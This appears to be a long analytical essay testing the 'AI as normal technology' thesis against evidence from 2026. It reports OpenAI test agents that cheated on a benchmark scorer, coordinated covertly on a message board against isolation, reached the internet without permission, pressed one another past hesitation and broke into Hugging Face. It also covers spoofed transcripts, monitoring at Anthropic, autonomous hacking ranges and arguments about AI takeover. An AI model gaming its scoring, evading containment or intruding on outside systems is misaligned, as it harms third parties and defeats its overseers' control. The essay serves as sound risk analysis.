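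Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and 13, so the public account of the preceding two months depends largely on what the company has said.

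The agents were trying to get a good score. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours they found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheat. Many reasoned that the program would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

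OpenAI compares this with an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor, who use the same example, predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The ExploitGym agents were ineffective, since days of work didn't improve their scores, but they still broke into another company.

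### Warning signs that didn't stop the tests

Early failures protect people only if a system misbehaves while little is at stake and the organisation responds. OpenAI's timeline shows that the models did misbehave early.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note asking other agents for a file | |
| Late May | One reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
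| July 4 to 8 | Their heavy activity brought down a shared service | Security staff rebuilt the service, wiping the message board without realising its importance, and tests resumed |
| July 8 to 13 | They rebuilt the board, got back online and broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
| July 19 to 20 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, start stopping the tests and connect the activity to Hugging Face |

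Nearly ten weeks passed between the first note and the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The staff who led the response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though another team had seen some of the activity in May.

Training may have made the behaviour worse. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training rewarded models that cheated in this way, and OpenAI found out how often this had happened only after the intrusion. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, by contrast, a robot that steals paperclips gets shut down and redesigned.

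Narayanan and Kapoor also expect early tests to catch systems that take orders too literally or lack common sense. But some agents understood the problem. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, though it also served the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's system, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

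OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deception and similar misbehaviour are engineering problems, because OpenAI already had a tool that could detect such behaviour. But the company had lowered its safeguards for these tests to find out what the models could do, and an engineering solution doesn't help much if it is switched off when a model is least predictable.

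### Whether a test counts as deployment

Anthropic also had such accidents. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI also describes a software maintainer who refused malicious code. The rate under test conditions doesn't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but it suggests that the July intrusion wasn't a freak event.

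Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these incidents fit their thesis. A model on a sealed machine can't damage another company, so the harm began when the agents gained access to real systems, which is what deployment means. If so, the thesis survives, but deployment can happen without a company deciding on it, as it did when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet despite its efforts to keep them off.

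The conclusion that people needn't worry much about development is harder to defend. A law that applied only when a company released a product would never have covered OpenAI's research model. The model also gained access to Hugging Face on its own while OpenAI was still assessing it, rather than being given access after behaving well in lesser roles. The monitoring and access limits that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would have helped, but only if OpenAI had applied them from the start of training.

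### What limited the damage

The harm was limited partly because the agents had a narrow aim. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. The limited harm shows little about how well anyone would cope with a system that was trying to cause harm, since nobody stopped these agents from doing much worse during the days they had access.

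The agents also interfered with each other's work. One posted on the message board that another's activity was blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Large groups of AI agents evidently have coordination problems too, but several hundred of these agents still broke in.

Hugging Face's defences are better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rely mainly on defences outside the developer, such as better cybersecurity, if an AI agent escaped from an obscure user and copied itself. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, though only after the agents had taken some data. It disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. AISI's example of a maintainer refusing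 malicious code is similar, because the code needed approval from somebody outside the AI company.

One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get. It does seem to be a major warning shot, but the idea that it might be the last is more speculative, because there may be many more clumsy accidents before any system can hide its misbehaviour completely. Still, according to noze's summary of the investigation, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they already couldn't assume that the records of what agents did were accurate.

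Anthropic now monitors its internal agents on a much larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people see about 50 of them. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents nearly always behave well, or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. OpenAI also had records of its agents' reasoning, but it found the full pattern only when it searched them again after the intrusion, using a monitor it had improved with what it knew by then.

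## Misuse by attackers and the practical obstacles they face

Unlike the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face to get a good test score, criminals, terrorists and hostile states who use AI are trying to do damage. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such attackers don't need to convince an employer or a regulator first. Slow adoption by firms therefore offers no protection against them.

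Kapoor and Narayanan rely on other obstacles, which differ from field to field. They say an attacker who gets the information for a biological attack from AI still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. About hacking, they argue mainly that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, yet they became core tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, though there is no comparable history of teenagers with biological weapons.

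### Weapons programmes that had money and staff

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued from past programmes that money, equipment and published research are not enough to make a biological weapon, though many people assume they are. Success also depended on how a programme organised and managed its work, and on whether its scientists could learn from each other. For her later book of the same name, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Her figures suggest that some programmes got little for their money.

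| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Weapons using several known diseases; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
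| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so staff need long practice, and their experience with one organism may not help much with another. Large projects also depend on collective knowledge that no single team member has. Secrecy makes all this harder, because people in a covert programme can't freely ask outsiders for help and often can't talk openly to each other.

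The jobs programme in Oakland suffered from half-hearted supporters, so it couldn't show whether commitment would have been enough. Aum's members were committed and needed no official's approval, but they still couldn't make their biological weapons work, which shows that commitment and freedom from bureaucracy don't make up for missing skill.

The scholars in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* called the book's empirical work outstanding. But most of its cases are states, which want weapons they can store and use reliably. Someone who only wants to kill people might settle for much less. Attackers can also change methods. Aum failed with biological weapons, but in 1995 it killed about a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. And a slow programme can stay hidden. According to an Arms Control Association book review, very little was known about the American and Soviet programmes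 between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet bioweapons scientist defected.

Tacit knowledge matters for nuclear weapons too. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it.

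An American experiment points partly the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, none of them familiar with nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but did not have to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and an institution that can manage a large construction project. AI seems most likely to help with the design, which the three physicists managed without it.

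### Whether AI can supply the missing know-how

The obvious reply to this history is that those programmes had no AI. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been, "and perhaps cannot" be, formulated explicitly. How much AI could help depends largely on whether it can be. If people have simply never written it down, a model trained on a vast number of laboratory reports might work it out, and might explain to a beginner why an experiment failed. AI could also make secrecy easier, since a small group could question a model instead of recruiting specialists who might talk.

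Ouagrham-Gormley found that users of automated biology equipment still needed experience to adapt it and to notice when something had gone wrong, despite predictions that it would let untrained people do skilled work. Her research gives some reason to doubt that AI advice will let untrained attackers do such work, because a beginner may likewise not recognise a bad answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether LLMs help novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

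The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants received only safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. Nobody told them which materials they needed, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person is too small to show which group was better. The work was hard, since very few people in either group succeeded even with unlimited retries.

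The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. Everyone overestimated the novices, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. They chose this analysis after the main results were in, so it deserves less weight. Still, it suggests that an enormous effect, such as a fivefold increase, is unlikely for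 these people and models.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. With more than eight weeks, the AI group might also have completed more tasks than the internet group.

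But the models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The popularity of YouTube complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. Video can apparently convey some know-how that is hard to put into words. Tacit knowledge is therefore a less reliable obstacle than the term suggests, with or without AI.

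### What the trial leaves open

Participants in the trial had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and they never used a model released in 2026. Models have become far better at software since then. This doesn't prove that they have improved as much at giving laboratory advice, but the 1.4-fold estimate can't be assumed to describe current models.

We can learn even less from it about trained attackers. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's suggestions and ask better follow-up questions, so they may gain more than novices do. Even the same relative gain would matter more to them, because a 1.4-fold improvement adds 2 percentage points to a 5% chance of success but 16 points to a 40% chance. But far fewer people are trained, and those who are need less help.

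The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. A real attempt would therefore be harder than the trial, with or without AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

AI developers assess danger differently, by comparing each model with thresholds they set themselves. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity. Such ratings concern what a model can do, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with models that they often used badly. A model could therefore cross a developer's threshold and still make little difference to novices. OpenAI's rating is also about hacking, where the attacker may not need a skilled person.

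### Simulated attacks on company networks

A test of hacking can include most of the real task, because the work happens on computers. AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

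The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on technology that controls industrial equipment. In April, the earlier version had got stuck in that range's office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

In December AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. It had stronger security than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weaknesses planted for the models to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it, as AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra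 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
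| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each, so the difference between them could easily be luck. The later change is too large to be luck. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones on average but never solved Zero Energy, while its successors solved Zero Energy in every run that finished.

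The successful attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

The models also found routes that experts had missed. Diario TI reports that specialists from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. A risk estimate based only on known routes would have been near zero.

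### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A model could therefore retry failed steps freely, and long plans are most likely to succeed under those conditions. AISI said it couldn't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services from the start, though without a password. This let them skip part of the work of breaking in, which can be difficult in a real attack.

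Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. They also aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh is right, and his warning matters most for banks and defence companies, which can afford such teams.

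Other omissions make the ranges harder to attack than real networks. Zero Energy had none of the old, half-forgotten systems found on most company networks, and no employees for an attacker to trick. Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many live networks. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK companies by themselves. Criminals can usually choose their victims, so a model doesn't have to beat a good security team if enough organisations lack one or are slow to install patches.

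An attacker also has to obtain a suitable model without its safeguards. This mainly delays attackers, because anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's tests of open-weight models.

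A long attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with the closed models it matched. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained well below the latest closed models. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra to appear during 2027.

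### Attacks on real organisations

The evidence from real attacks is patchier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude Code. The case shows that a capable attacker can use a commercial model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, but this group was skilled, so the case doesn't show what an amateur could do.

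Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used its model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic could not have monitored their use of it. Known cases may therefore be a poor guide to how often attackers misuse AI.

By late 2026, British officials were describing AI-assisted attacks as common. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that organisations reported more such attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. One large attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK's welfare system. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "AI-enabled" and that some services were still offline a week later.

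"AI-enabled" could mean that AI ran the whole break-in or that it wrote one convincing email. The number of reports may also have risen partly because victims now look for signs of AI. Even so, these reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that practical obstacles keep attackers from using AI at all. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, but won't change their goals much. That would mean a lot more crime and spying, a serious problem but not the catastrophe that AI-risk arguments describe.

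### Why the obstacles differ

Biology and computing differ in ways that matter a great deal to an attacker.

| | Biology | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Mostly advise a person | Carry out much of the attack itself |
| Physical needs | Materials, equipment and premises | A computer and a connection |
| Learning from failure | Slow, and the cause is often unclear | Often immediate |
| Repeating a success | A method may fail in another laboratory | Copying is nearly free until defenders fix the flaw |

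The first row matters most. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners worked with a model's help, and they could ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or spoil the experiment. In AISI's ranges, the model acted on its own. The 5.2% in the first study and the 12 out of 12 in the second therefore don't show that AI has more knowledge of hacking than of biology. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

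Feedback explains much of the remaining difference between hacking and biological work. A hacker usually learns at once whether a step worked. Someone working with living cells may wait days for a result and still not know whether the instructions, the materials or their own technique caused a failure, so persistence helps them much less.

Attackers still face some obstacles in computing. According to a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, if attackers and defenders have similar tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, insiders, and operations that combine hacking with physical effects. The Cooling Tower result suggests that AI may be making progress on these combined operations, although the simulation was small and had no defenders.

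Cyberattacks face fewer practical obstacles than biological attacks, but people can more often repair the damage. A government department can restore its computers after a week of disruption. To kill large numbers of people, hackers would have to do something much harder, such as keeping power or water shut off for a long time while engineers tried to restore it. A contagious disease could keep spreading with no further effort by the attacker. The obstacles to biological attacks therefore need to be much more reliable, and a small chance that they fail matters more than a large chance of another stolen database.

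These obstacles may also weaken. Hong and colleagues note that their results may not apply once developers connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. A model that could run experiments and read the results itself would no longer need a beginner to do the lab work, and biology would become more like computing. Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that this will take longer than enthusiasts expect, because new machines rarely automate every part of a task.

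## Whether an AI's own plans would work on people and institutions

An AI system pursuing its own goals would lack the body, bank account and home that a criminal using AI already has, and would have to find substitutes by hacking, earning money or getting people to help. In many takeover stories, it does this without serious trouble. Critics consider this the most naive part of the case for catastrophe, because the plan works only if people and institutions react as the AI expects.

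### Plans that meet no resistance

Adam Elkus's 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* compares the imaginary AI mastermind with a real human one, Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely in secret with a handful of advisers. Putin needed to know who in Ukraine would collaborate and who would fight, and he depended on informants, spies and officers who reported what he wanted to hear. Elkus uses Clausewitz's word "friction" for the difficulties a plan meets in practice, and thinks other people are its greatest source. He complains that in AI takeover stories only the humans encounter friction.

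Elkus also notes that many people have studied how a machine might misread human orders, but hardly anyone has studied how humans would confound a machine that was trying to direct them. Uber and Lyft drivers have banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares, and much internet traffic comes from fake users created to fool automated counts. An AI that learned about people from such data would be learning partly from activity meant to deceive software.

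These examples make an easy takeover less believable, though Elkus himself says they don't decisively refute the scenarios. Friction ruined Putin's plan for a quick victory, but Ukraine still suffered a long and very bloody war. The drivers could test the software day after day until they learned how it responded, but people facing a hostile AI for the first time would have had no such practice.

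*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, compares AI-doom scenarios to films about a lone genius. *The Imitation Game* shows Alan Turing and about six colleagues breaking the German codes, but thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and hundreds of women operated the machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom similarly imagines one system that redesigns itself and then gains control of the world. But Meta credited 736 people with helping to build its Llama 3.1 models, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. According to the article, there will probably also be many copies of any powerful system, serving different customers. A person loses to the best chess software but has a much fairer fight with chess software of her own.

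One of the essay's reassurances is less convincing now. It imagines a science chatbot telling its user that an experiment would go faster if someone hacked into another organisation's data centre, and says there would be no reason to give the chatbot the power to do this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, for a roughly similar reason.

A third objection is that a takeover plan would need trial and error. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched an AI that designs proteins, orders them by email and gets an unwitting person to mix them, which starts a chain of ever smaller and deadlier machines. In the sketch, the first attempt succeeds. But the computation needed to simulate molecules exactly grows so fast with their number that chemists use approximations, then run experiments to find out whether those were good enough. Other steps fail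 because the AI lacks information. No system, however clever, can work out a stranger's password from a few messages that contain no clue to it.

Experiments take time, need a laboratory and can attract attention. Because a failure may alert opponents, retries would help the AI much less than they would help a planner whose failures go unnoticed. Waiting for a better moment is also risky, because the developer may replace the system with a successor that has different goals. Some systems might therefore act too early and fail, which would warn everybody.

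This is a strong objection to stories in which everyone dies in an afternoon, but it is weaker when the AI's job is already to run experiments. A model in charge of a drug company's laboratory could learn a great deal by trial and error without arousing suspicion, since the company would be paying for the trials. People may also ignore a warning, as OpenAI did before the July intrusion.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

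Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer such objections in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They tell a takeover story but don't expect events to follow it. They argue that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Someone playing chess against a top program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. Nobody can trace each molecule of an ice cube in hot water, but the ice will melt. On this view, if a critic can show that a particular plan would fail, the AI would choose a better one.

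The reasoning is sound for chess, because people have watched programs win an enormous number of games. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete against a civilisation, so confidence that it would win needs other support. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a very large gap in ability, and it requires ability to matter more than any other advantage either side has. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and a strong player can beat a program that starts without its queen and both rooks. In a real conflict, people would start with the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI. Greater ability can make up for some of that disadvantage, but we don't know how much.

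Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems only about as capable as people could defeat humanity. He estimated that training such a system would take so much computing power that its owner could afterwards use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers beyond anyone's control. If they then wanted to defeat humanity, they would have both numbers and economic resources.

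This answers the point about Bletchley Park well. If a great project takes thousands of workers, a system that can copy itself can supply them. It also makes friction less mysterious, because armies of ordinary people face friction constantly and some of them still win wars.

But Karnofsky's case also assumes that the copies want the same thing, keep working together when their owners intervene, and keep their computers running, which belong to other people until late in the scenario. The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform are about one ten-thousandth of the number Karnofsky estimates. Copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. If the model misjudges how a government will react, a hundred million copies may all misjudge it in the same way.

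The number of copies matters less if humans have as many on their side, as Understanding AI predicts they will. Karnofsky worries that those copies might have the same faults as the ones they are supposed to stop. The question is then whether an owner can trust one AI system to guard against another. Chess software doesn't help answer it, because a chess program never has a reason to let its opponent win.

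### Two abilities that a takeover would need

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on AI being much better than people at the abilities that matter in a conflict with them, including predicting what people will do and persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction about both abilities in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect to find few real tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the best possible performance.

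They predicted, for example, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They allowed that humans may have small weaknesses at these tasks, such as poor calibration in forecasters and limited patience in persuaders.

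The AI Futures Project agrees that chance limits what anyone can forecast, but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of superforecasters and better ways to combine their answers later improved on that. The group compares treating the current record as the limit to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that light goes no faster. It makes the same argument about persuasion, saying that someone who had never left their village could hardly have imagined a person as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

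Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never assumed the limit on forecasting accuracy is fixed. Better polling and better tools, including AI, improve forecasts. They claim only that forecasting doesn't benefit from huge amounts of calculation the way chess does, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast nearly as well as the available data allow.

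That clarifies the prediction but also makes it harder to disprove. If the human team is allowed to use ever better AI, then AI alone can beat the team only when the people in it make the answers worse. This happens in chess, so the prediction could still fail. For a takeover, though, AI should be compared with the officials and voters it would actually face, few of whom work in trained forecasting teams.

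### How the forecasting prediction has fared

The best direct test is a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Developers enter bots, usually language models with added research tools. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

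| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, the bots were far behind and not obviously catching up. A year later they had almost caught up. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for that season runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so a small lead for either side could easily go undetected in a tournament of this size.

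In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, and in summer four did. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten.

AI's results look better in open competitions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But a high rank in the Cup depends partly on answering many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a fairly plain bot came 33rd in a field of 1,130 in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd when compared only with the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that group.

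de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but he had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, so he has changed his mind in public.

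Stories about trading profits are weaker evidence, because with so many people trading, a few would have spectacular returns by luck, and those are the ones we hear about. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes him. Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

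The forecasting prediction still holds as worded, since the bots haven't meaningfully outperformed a trained team. Even a clear win for the bots would not quite settle it, because the tournaments cover much more than geopolitics, including questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

But this was a prediction about a ceiling, and the bots have only just come near it. Both sides would expect a period of rough equality, though the AI Futures Project expects the bots to pull ahead afterward, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the equality to last. The record of human forecasters gives the project some support, because skill used to make a big difference. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

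If the ceiling is real, it limits hostile planners too. An AI could not safely base a plan on how the public would respond a year later if it could predict an election no better than a good team of people. It would have to watch, adjust and try again, as people do, so Elkus's friction would apply to it in full.

### How the persuasion prediction has fared

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

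The researchers paid the human debaters bonuses of up to £1,000 and let them choose which proposals to argue for. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 4 days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
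| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | Two sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically clear amount. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

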